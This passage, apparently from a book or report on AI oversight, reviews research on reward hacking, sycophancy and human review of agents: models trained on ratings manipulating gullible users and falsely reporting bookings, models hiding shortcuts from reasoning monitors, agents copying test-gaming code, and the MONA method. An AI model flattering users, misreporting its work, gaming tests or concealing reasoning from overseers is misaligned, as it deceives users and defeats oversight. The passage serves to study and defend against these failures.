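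Each new metric is also a proxy. The best set of metrics for one collection of simulated social conversations covered only 60 per cent of the points people made. The other 40 per cent are like the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. In the third stage of the puzzle experiment, the agent began to overthink and its success rate dipped. This could be overoptimisation, though one dip in one game is weak evidence for it.

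How often people correct an agent can itself become a metric. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose giving an agent more freedom in a skill when people correct its work less often than before and below a set rate, provided that a person also approves the promotion. The agent automatically loses that freedom if corrections become too frequent. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low rate can also mean the reviewer has stopped checking carefully, so they recommend occasional planted checks to test whether the reviewer is still paying attention.

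## What happens when the feedback itself becomes the target?

A system trained or steered by human approval learns to do whatever earns approval. Good work usually earns it, which is why the method is useful, but flattery and false reports of success can earn it too. Feedback is therefore another proxy, and optimising it too strongly can make the results worse, as Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models. When the feedback comes from a person, the system can also influence what that person believes and does before giving a rating.

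### Training on users' ratings

Companies that run chatbots get free ratings from users, usually as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training and almost always behaved well. It talked with users simulated by language models, which rated its replies. The researchers trained it to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

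| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about personal problems | Support for the user's wish to do something harmful | Encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking | News of a successful booking, although the booking tool had returned an error the user couldn't see | Report success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A pleasant experience after the user took the risk, which raised later ratings | Leave out the bad consequences |
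| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles and grew more extreme as training went on. In the booking setting, the error message even included an instruction not to give false information.

In these first experiments every simulated user rewarded the harmful replies, which is unrealistic, especially for conversations about personal problems. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on those conversations with only 2 per cent of users susceptible. Before each conversation, the model received notes describing the user as gullible or independent. It learned to behave well with the independent users and harmfully with the gullible ones. In one pair of tests, a chef called Mateo admitted to shouting at his staff and his wife and asked for help. The model praised him for facing the problem when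 the notes described him as independent, but blamed his family and staff and told him to assert his dominance when they described him as gullible.

A simple calculation shows why such a small group can matter. Suppose an honest reply earns 1 point from most users and 0.5 from susceptible ones, while a flattering reply earns 0 from most users and 1 from susceptible ones. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, being honest with everyone averages 0.99 points and flattering everyone averages 0.02. Flattering only the susceptible users and being honest with the rest averages 1.00, the highest possible score. A developer watching the average would hardly notice the extra 0.01 points, but training still rewards the model for gaining them.

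Two safeguards that developers might reasonably try did not work well. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the data, the model's harmful behaviour hardly declined, but its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language improved, which made it look safer than it was. The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to discourage users from making them. When a user who wanted a festival pass mentioned disliking subtitles, the model suggested trying a short film first and did not mention the booking error. GPT-4o-mini could recognise open encouragement of drug use, but it often missed subtle steering of this kind.

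The simulated users rewarded harm because the researchers' instructions made them, and the study can't show how many real people would. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough. This is persuasive as long as the model can identify that minority, which the notes made easy. In further experiments, where half the users were susceptible, the model also learned from subtler cues, although in some cases it had slightly more trouble telling the two groups apart. Feedback from paid raters is safer in this respect, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

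Paid raters still make mistakes, and a model can learn to exploit those mistakes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied models that answered questions and wrote programs. The models were trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses a reward learned from people's judgements. The researchers found that this training taught the models to persuade human evaluators even when the answers were wrong. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, but a convincing wrong answer earned the same reward as a correct one.

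To check that the reward was responsible, the researchers also trained models directly on correctness, rewarding them only if their answer was right or their program passed every test. Correctness went up, but the evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, this training didn't reward better explanations. The explanations were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often marked themselves as unsure. An owner who compared the two kinds of training by approval could easily have chosen the worse one.

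### The April 2025 update to ChatGPT

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the underlying model, GPT-4o, that made it markedly more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

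The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave each signal, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, and a flattering answer scores 6 and 9.

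| Weight of user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The preferred answer changes once ratings count for more than a third of the reward, although neither answer has changed.

Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the good results and released the update. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

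The trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of information as the new reward. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on thumbs-up ratings will do well in a trial that counts them. The expert testers judged the model independently, but they could offer only an impression.

The company's written goals did not prevent the failure either. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the document setting out how OpenAI's models should behave has an entire section against sycophancy. OpenAI had therefore stated this part of its goal, but the combined rewards still favoured sycophancy.

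OpenAI then promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliable or unsuitable behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, gave more weight to testers' impressions, and planned an optional early trial in which users could comment before some releases. The rule on blocking releases matters most because testers previously had no formal power to stop a release over their doubts. OpenAI announced these measures within a week of withdrawing the update, before there was evidence of whether they would work.

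The episode lasted only a few days because the model's flattery was obvious to many users. The selective behaviour that Williams and colleagues produced would have been much harder to notice, since 98 per cent of users would have seen nothing wrong.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer can read it for signs of a shortcut. But penalising a model when these signs appear also rewards it for leaving them out of its reasoning.

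Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which this happened. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main findings:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
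| Features of the solutions that go with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Judging by the solutions, the problem seemed to have grown, but an overseer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that it had shrunk by more than half. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the silent ones rose from 11 to 46. This estimate is rough because Google counted signs of shortcuts rather than the shortcuts themselves.

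Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of training as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in the first run, though it comes from one pair of runs. The size of the effect may also vary between models. Cheng notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

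OpenAI's earlier paper *CoT Monitoring* found that rewarding agents partly on a monitor's reading of their reasoning can improve them when optimisation is light. Under strong optimisation, its agents kept taking shortcuts but stopped revealing them in their reasoning. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) give the accidental run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Without such a penalty, the model gains nothing by changing its reasoning, so the reasoning remains useful as evidence.

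This policy does not guarantee honest reasoning. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites an experiment by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which penalising only a model's final actions also led it to conceal shortcuts. Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason privately and found that the reasoning consisted mostly of excuses for whatever the training had rewarded. In such a case, the overseer would see the bad action and a plausible justification for it, but no sign of a deliberate plan.

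Developers could catch such effects earlier if they measured which parts of training make a behaviour more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a mathematical framework for measuring this.

### When agents see what was accepted

Feedback can become a target even if nobody trains on it. Agents that share a workspace can see which work the system accepted and treat that as a guide to what it will accept next. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models.

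Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the test as faulty. Agents in teams could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't.

Agents started taking shortcuts even without a bad example to copy. Among agents that worked alone with an empty record, 30 of 68 broke the rule after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents in teams that did not read this statement, only 4 of 68 broke the rule. The statement was true and gave no permission to cheat, but it showed the agents what the automatic check would reward.

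Shortcuts then spread quickly. In the teams, 94 per cent of agents that saw an accepted shortcut broke the rule, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The next table shows the percentage of agents that broke the rule in a separate experiment, which varied the number of accepted shortcuts in the record.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
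| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. It saw an accepted shortcut in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them. The order of the models may depend on the setting, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied shortcuts far more often than GPT-5.5. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) also found that such behaviour can pass between agents through code alone, and that some leading commercial models adopt it from weaker open ones. That study points out that an agent needs both the skill and the willingness to take a shortcut. Claude's reports in Vaid's experiments make a lack of skill an unlikely explanation for its restraint.

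Agents often copied a shortcut even when the record showed that it had been rejected. When Vaid added a line to the record stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 shortcuts, and nearly all were labelled "rejected" in the record. Still, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a shortcut there used one themselves. Vaid suggests that agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, which fits the fall in copying when the label changed. Vaid's second explanation is that the record shows agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, which would explain why many copied even rejected work.

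Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the system had accepted anything. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents broke the rule after seeing a single cheating teammate. This fell to 12 after one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two warnings. In another experiment, the rate of rule-breaking after one warning was 20 per cent if the shortcut had no label, but 82 per cent if the record marked it as accepted.

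The habit also carried over to new work in some settings. On a second problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted shortcut cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39 per cent. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission was labelled as accepted, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But when those networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

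These results suggest that an owner who finds a bad result in a shared record should remove it and repair the test, because relabelling the result leaves the method visible. Starting again with new agents would probably help too. Vaid planted the first shortcut in most of the experiments, and every task contained a test that no honest solution could pass, so the rates do not apply to ordinary projects with sound tests.

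### Rewarding each step by a forecast

In the failures described so far, a single action earned undeserved approval. In a longer job, an agent can also use its early steps to influence how an overseer or a test will evaluate its later ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, which they define as needing at least two steps that are each necessary for the undeserved reward.

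The usual response to reward hacking is to notice the bad behaviour and change the reward. This fails if the overseer can't recognise the behaviour as bad. Researchers at Google DeepMind therefore looked for a way to train agents that doesn't depend on detecting bad behaviour. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, combines short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer.

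Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action at step i that gives the highest expected value of

r_i + γ × r_(i+1) + γ² × r_(i+2) + … + γ^(T−i) × r_T

Here r_i is the reward for the current step, T is the last step, and γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Training passes later rewards back to the earlier actions that made them possible. Such agents learn both to plan and to prepare a later deception in this way.

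MONA trains the agent to maximise only

r_i + A_i

A_i is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the job. The overseer gives it without seeing the action's results, and later rewards don't count towards the current step. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer.

Suppose that an agent has to turn a request into tests and then write code that passes them. It receives up to 1 point for tests that are valid and correct, and up to 1 point for the share of those tests that its code passes. Nobody checks whether the tests cover the whole request. The agent can write varied tests, or it can write correct but very simple ones that all expect the same answer. These scores are illustrative:

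| First step | Score for the tests | Score for the code | Total used by ordinary training | Score MONA uses for the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tests | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Simple tests with one answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Under ordinary training, the simple tests score 0.3 points higher because they make the second step trivial. Under MONA the two choices score the same, so the agent has no incentive to choose the simple tests, even if the overseer doesn't notice that they are a trick. But if varied tests contained an occasional mistake and scored 0.95, the simple ones would score higher under MONA too. An overseer who takes coverage into account could correct that with a better forecast.

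Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. A MONA agent has an incentive to influence the rewards for its current step but not the states or rewards of later steps, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence them all. A MONA agent still has an incentive to make its current action look better than it is.

### What the MONA experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues built three artificial settings where multi-step reward hacking was possible. In each, they trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and with MONA, and gave both groups the same scores and approvals.

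| Setting | Shortcut learned in ordinary training | Result with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then code | Simple tests that made the code easy to pass | Lower score on the agent's own tests, higher score on held-out tests |
| Rewriting a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then deciding on the rewritten text | Hints at the nationality in the tone of the text | Decisions that did not depend on nationality |
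| Pushing one box into a hole in view of a camera | Blocking the camera with one box and scoring with both | One box in the hole, as intended |

The first two settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, and had only two steps. In the test-writing setting, an overseer who saw only the training score would have chosen the ordinary agent, the worse of the two. Both kinds of agent tried simple tests during training, but only the ordinary agent learned to rely on them. The model was already good at these programming problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers had to tell it that it was a bad programmer. They think this may have affected what it tried.

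In the loan setting, the researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent hardly ever triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the agent's score fell sharply. It had described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English teacher's with more doubt. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

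The penalty does not seem to have caused this hidden signalling. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed it, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the ordinary agent still used hints. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. In Google's 2026 run, by contrast, the comparison suggested that the penalty was the cause.

The camera setting was a simple grid in which the researchers could vary how far ahead the agent planned. The agent gained 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move, and the game ended when the camera saw a box enter the hole. Pushing in one box in 10 moves would earn 0.9 points, while blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes in 30 moves would earn 1.7. Agents that planned only one step ahead and relied on good forecasts pushed in one box. Those with longer horizons learned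 to block the camera. When the researchers added errors to the forecasts, agents needed a longer horizon to do the job well, but even with large errors, agents with some horizons performed well without blocking the camera.

These settings show that the mechanism works where the designers have put a trap. They are much simpler than jobs that take agents hours or days, and none tests whether a person could give useful forecasts for thousands of different steps.

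### Process supervision and the source of approval

MONA builds on process supervision, in which an overseer scores each step of the work as well as, or instead of, the final result. Uesato and colleagues applied process supervision to mathematical word problems in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues developed it further in 2023. It gives a model more detailed guidance than a single final score, but it does not by itself prevent multi-step reward hacking. In the MONA experiments, the ordinary agents also received a score for every step, but they still learned the shortcuts because training rewarded them for the total.

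| Method | What earns the reward | Can later success reward an earlier step? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | The final result | Yes |
| Process supervision with ordinary training | Each step, with the scores added up | Yes |
| Step scores calculated from outcomes | Each step, by how well the job later turns out | Yes, through the score |
| MONA | Each step, by a forecast made before the outcome | No |

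The third method is popular because a computer can produce the scores without human work. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of it in the loan setting. Instead of using a forecast, they had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the copy's success as the approval for the rewritten text. The agent quickly learned to influence the copy by hinting at nationality, although the training was still short-sighted. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step looks sensible, not on how it turns out.

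This limits who can give the approval. In the safest version, the overseer judges whether a step would help them finish the job themselves, which restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that the overseer will usually do better by predicting how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, since people can often judge a plan they could not have made. The overseer could also delegate the forecast to, for example, a research team or a prediction market, in which people bet on the outcome. But traders might spot the hidden hint about nationality and correctly predict a high score for the agent. The overseer would then rely on their bets and reward the trick without knowing it existed.

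Liang and colleagues (2025) propose nearly the opposite remedy for flattery, which is to show the overseer a simulation of what happens after the advice and only then ask for a rating. This would probably help with the false bookings in the study by Williams and colleagues, because a user who arrives at a restaurant and finds no table booked is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback on outcomes again rewards an agent for arranging outcomes that look good. Outcomes are useful evidence in jobs where the agent can't alter how they appear, as with a restaurant's own list of bookings, but forecasts are safer where it can.

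### What short-sighted training gives up

An agent trained with MONA will generally earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. Some of the lost reward would have come from tricks, and some from good plans that no overseer understood. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move, so MONA would probably never have taught it. Losing it would have served no purpose, because the rules of Go define winning exactly.

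Farquhar and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that developers did not yet need MONA, since they could still detect and correct most reward hacking before it did serious harm. They recommended it for when even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer does not trust the monitor. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about 18 months later, so more developers may now face such cases. A compromise is to let the agent count rewards for a limited number of steps ahead and rely on approval after that. In the camera setting, counting rewards further ahead tended to improve performance but also made the agent more likely to find the trick.

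MONA would prevent only some of the failures other researchers found. In the advice setting of Williams and colleagues, the model earned higher ratings later in the conversation by persuading users to take a risk. MONA would remove that incentive as long as the approval came first, but it would not stop the model from flattering a user in a single reply. It also has no effect on agents that copy a shortcut from a shared record, because they do so without further training. Even in the test-writing setting, an agent could store the expected answers in its code and earn full marks in one step.

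An agent trained with MONA could still plan a deception, because MONA only removes the reward for learning to do so during this stage of training. The agent might have acquired the habit earlier, or might learn to plan in ways the training did not intend, an objection Richard Ngo raised against short-sighted training in 2020.

The method works best when each step is small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. The overseer may not be able to tell what a single line of code is for, while a day's work in one step could contain a complete trick. Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no longer than the largest piece of work the overseer can evaluate reliably, and always too short for the agent to do unacceptable damage within it. For a very capable agent, the steps might have to be very short, and the overseer would then have to make many more forecasts.

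## Can human reviewers keep up?

Human reviewers can't keep up if they have to approve every action of a fast agent. After a few dozen requests, most of them approve almost anything. They have a better chance if they agree a plan, watch for trouble, and save their close attention for irreversible actions. Human involvement improved agents' work in several earlier experiments, but reviewers can only provide that benefit if they are paying attention.

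### What people do with approval requests

Until recently, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent presented a whole plan for approval, they rejected it 39 per cent of the time.

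A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the test replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

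The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own database is at risk. People who click quickly may also reach 50 requests sooner, which could explain part of the decline. Anthropic published the test to justify replacing these requests with an automatic check by default. Even so, one in seven is a very low catch rate for an obviously dangerous command.

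Many users had already stopped reviewing individual commands. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request. These rules were often broad enough to cover nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks turned off.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed how supervision changes as people gain experience with Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 per cent. (A turn is one stretch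 of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.)

Fewer approvals therefore don't necessarily mean less oversight. Someone who approves each command has little reason to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong, and may see more of what matters. The shop's owner could approve 40 sensible edits one by one without noticing that the agent was redesigning the search page instead of the checkout. An owner who had agreed a plan and was watching the trial site would probably notice. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* describes approving a whole plan as shifting oversight from single steps to the overall strategy, where users most want to exercise judgement. The much higher rejection rate for plans is consistent with this, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

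However, an interruption doesn't always mean that the user caught a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to continue, so they may have supervised it differently from the start.

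Within Anthropic, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This is encouraging, although Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. But among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and only 67 per cent on complex ones, so there was less supervision on the tasks where a reviewer would have more to check. Both percentages are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

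### Does supervising an agent weaken the supervisor?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that tedious prompts are only part of the problem. In their view, developers build agents in ways that make oversight hard, and long use of automation then weakens the skills that oversight requires.

Human reviewers struggle partly because of how oversight is designed. A user who wants a job done must also check that it is done safely, judging each request like an expert while remembering the plan and everything the agent has done so far. The evidence is spread across reasoning, tool calls and messages between components, some of which disappear before anyone can read them. Under this load, people fall back on quick judgements. They show automation bias, accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and anchoring, which makes them more likely to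 agree with an answer they see before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

In 1983, Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". As a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and loses track of the situation. The operator is then least prepared for the rare emergency that the machine can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues think this now applies to AI agents, and cite research that links sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and loss of skill.

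They also describe how the damage can compound. A tired reviewer approves plans that are confident and easy to skim. If the developer trains the agent on those approvals, the agent learns to write more such plans, which make the next reviewer less careful.

The evidence that reviewers miss dangerous commands is stronger than the evidence that they suffer a lasting loss of skill. Anthropic's test measured the missed commands directly, while the evidence on skill comes mostly from other settings. One study found weaker connectivity in the brains of people who wrote essays with a language model, but it did not follow people who had supervised agents for months, and Mitchell and colleagues call it initial evidence. Their claim that oversight degrades the overseer is plausible, but testing it still requires a study of the same reviewers before and after long use.

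Expertise seems to matter when an agent gets into difficulty. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions, in which Claude rated how well each user understood the task. When sessions ran into trouble, experts still reached a success that the session record could confirm in 15 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for novices. Novices gave up in 19 per cent of troubled sessions, and everyone else in 5 to 7 per cent. These comparisons controlled for the kind of work and its estimated value, but they are still correlations. If long reliance on agents weakens people's understanding of their own field, such recoveries should become rarer.

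### The case that people will adapt

One objection is that people will adjust, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The rise in interruptions among experienced users gives the objection some support. That rise is compatible with the low catch rate in Anthropic's test, because a person's attention can fade over an afternoon even while their skill as a supervisor grows over a year. But the objection depends on experienced users catching a larger share of serious mistakes, and neither set of data shows whether they do.

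A second objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their proposals are tools. But explanations can be wrong, users rarely study them closely, and no display can make up for a reviewer's exhaustion at the end of a ten-hour shift. A third objection is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that agents need oversight now, and that agents trained on human preferences learn from the judgement of tired raters.

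They first propose deliberate obstacles, like asking reviewers to record their own decision before they see the agent's, or to answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. An agent could finish a logical unit of work before presenting all its changes together, so the reviewer can see how they relate. Employers could rotate reviewers, enforce breaks, have people regularly do the underlying job without AI, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's work, as Weber and Taneja also suggest, and count how many the reviewer finds.

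Planted errors are the most useful of these, since they measure whether reviewers catch mistakes, which an approval rate can't. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that many of the remedies have drawbacks. Users may dislike systems that make them think harder, and monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance that managers could turn into a performance target. The paper collects these ideas from earlier research and proposes some new ones, but does not test them on people who supervise agents.

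### When a reviewer makes the result worse

Reviewers can also do harm by overruling a system that was right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better, on average, than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

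Suppose an AI system makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 90 right. A reviewer overrules 20 of them, including 5 of the 10 errors. This corrects half the errors but also reverses 15 correct decisions, so only 80 are now right.

Those experiments predate current agents, and they measured how accurate decisions were, whereas an overseer's main job may be to stop one rare disaster. Reviewers in Anthropic's 2026 test had the opposite problem and overruled the agent far too rarely. The 2026 experiment at Taobao suggests that timing and motivation also matter, since workers put in less effort when they took over a chat after the customer had become frustrated. A reviewer therefore needs information or skill that the agent lacks, and enough time to use it.

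### How much can one person review?

The first limit on human reviewers is time. In Anthropic's study of expertise, each user message led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average, and a typical session had about four such turns. A reviewer reading 240 words a minute would need 40 minutes to read the output of one session, and code is slower to read than prose.

For a larger operation, the daily load is

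minutes of review = N × f × m

where N is the number of actions, f the share flagged for review, and m the minutes spent on each. The number of mistakes that get through is

mistakes missed = E × (1 − s × c)

where E is the number of mistakes the agents make, s the share of those mistakes that fall among the flagged actions, and c the share of these that the reviewer catches.

Suppose a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day, of which 20 are mistakes. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of the actions its customers' agents took were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, 16 of the company's daily actions are irreversible. Suppose 2 of those 16 are mistakes that cost 1,000 pounds each, and the other 18 mistakes cost 10 pounds each. Without review, the mistakes cost 2,180 pounds a day. A careful reviewer catches 80 per cent of the mistakes they see, and a hurried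 one catches 5 per cent, the rate in Anthropic's test after 50 requests. Apart from Anthropic's two figures, the numbers are illustrative. Every review takes place before the action.

| Method | Actions reviewed | Time needed | Mistakes missed | Damage left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, 1 minute each | 2,000 | 33 hours | 4 | £436 |
| Everything, 12 seconds each | 2,000 | 6 hours 40 minutes | 19 | £2,071 |
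| A random tenth, 1 minute each | 200 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 18.4 | £2,006 |
| Irreversible actions only, 5 minutes each | 16 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 18.4 | £580 |

Careful review of everything prevents the most damage, but it would occupy at least four people all day, and they would be unlikely to stay careful. One person who tries to review everything catches almost nothing. The random sample and the review of irreversible actions miss the same number of mistakes, but reviewing irreversible actions prevents nine times as much damage because the reviewer's time goes to the actions where mistakes do the most damage.

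That advantage depends on someone correctly labelling the irreversible actions. If the software treats a change to old customer records as harmless, no reviewer will see it. Checking a random sample of actions can reveal such mistakes and gives an unbiased estimate of how often the agents go wrong. One person could review both the labelled actions and the sample in 4 hours 40 minutes.

Neither method catches an agent chasing an easy target. Each analysis that Park and Choi's agent produced while sign-ups stayed flat would probably have looked harmless to a reviewer. An owner also has to check regularly whether the work is achieving anything, and the faster the agent changes things, the more often the owner has to check.

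### Utah's schedule for an AI prescriber

A pilot in Utah shows how a regulator can reduce review in stages. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering acne treatments that an AI system prescribes without an office visit. The system can prescribe only creams and similar treatments from a pre-approved list, and only to adults whose acne is not severe. Published accounts give the same outline of the schedule for reducing review but differ on the details. The table compares ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) with ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which relies on the company's description.

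| Stage | Review | ASCO AI in Oncology | ABC News |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approval of every prescription before the patient gets it | One physician | Two physicians, independently |
| Up to 500 patients | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews every case afterwards | Daily | At least weekly |
| After that | A physician reviews a sample | Weekly | 10 per cent each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

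To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and the state's written approval, ABC News reports. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

Reviewing prescriptions before they are issued, and later switching to review afterwards, is sensible for a low-risk treatment. Advance review takes a lot of reviewers' time, so the pilot uses it only while nobody knows how the system behaves with real patients. Review afterwards can't stop a bad prescription from being issued, but the treatment is a cream, which patients can usually stop using if there is a problem.

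The conditions are weaker evidence of safety than they look. If the system seriously harmed 1 patient in 100, there would still be a 37 per cent chance that none of the first 100 came to harm. With 500 patients, that chance falls below 1 per cent. Physicians who see the AI's prescription first may also anchor on it, so 95 per cent agreement could reflect a good system or reviewers who have stopped looking closely. Having physicians write their own prescription first, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for reviewers in general, would help distinguish between these explanations.

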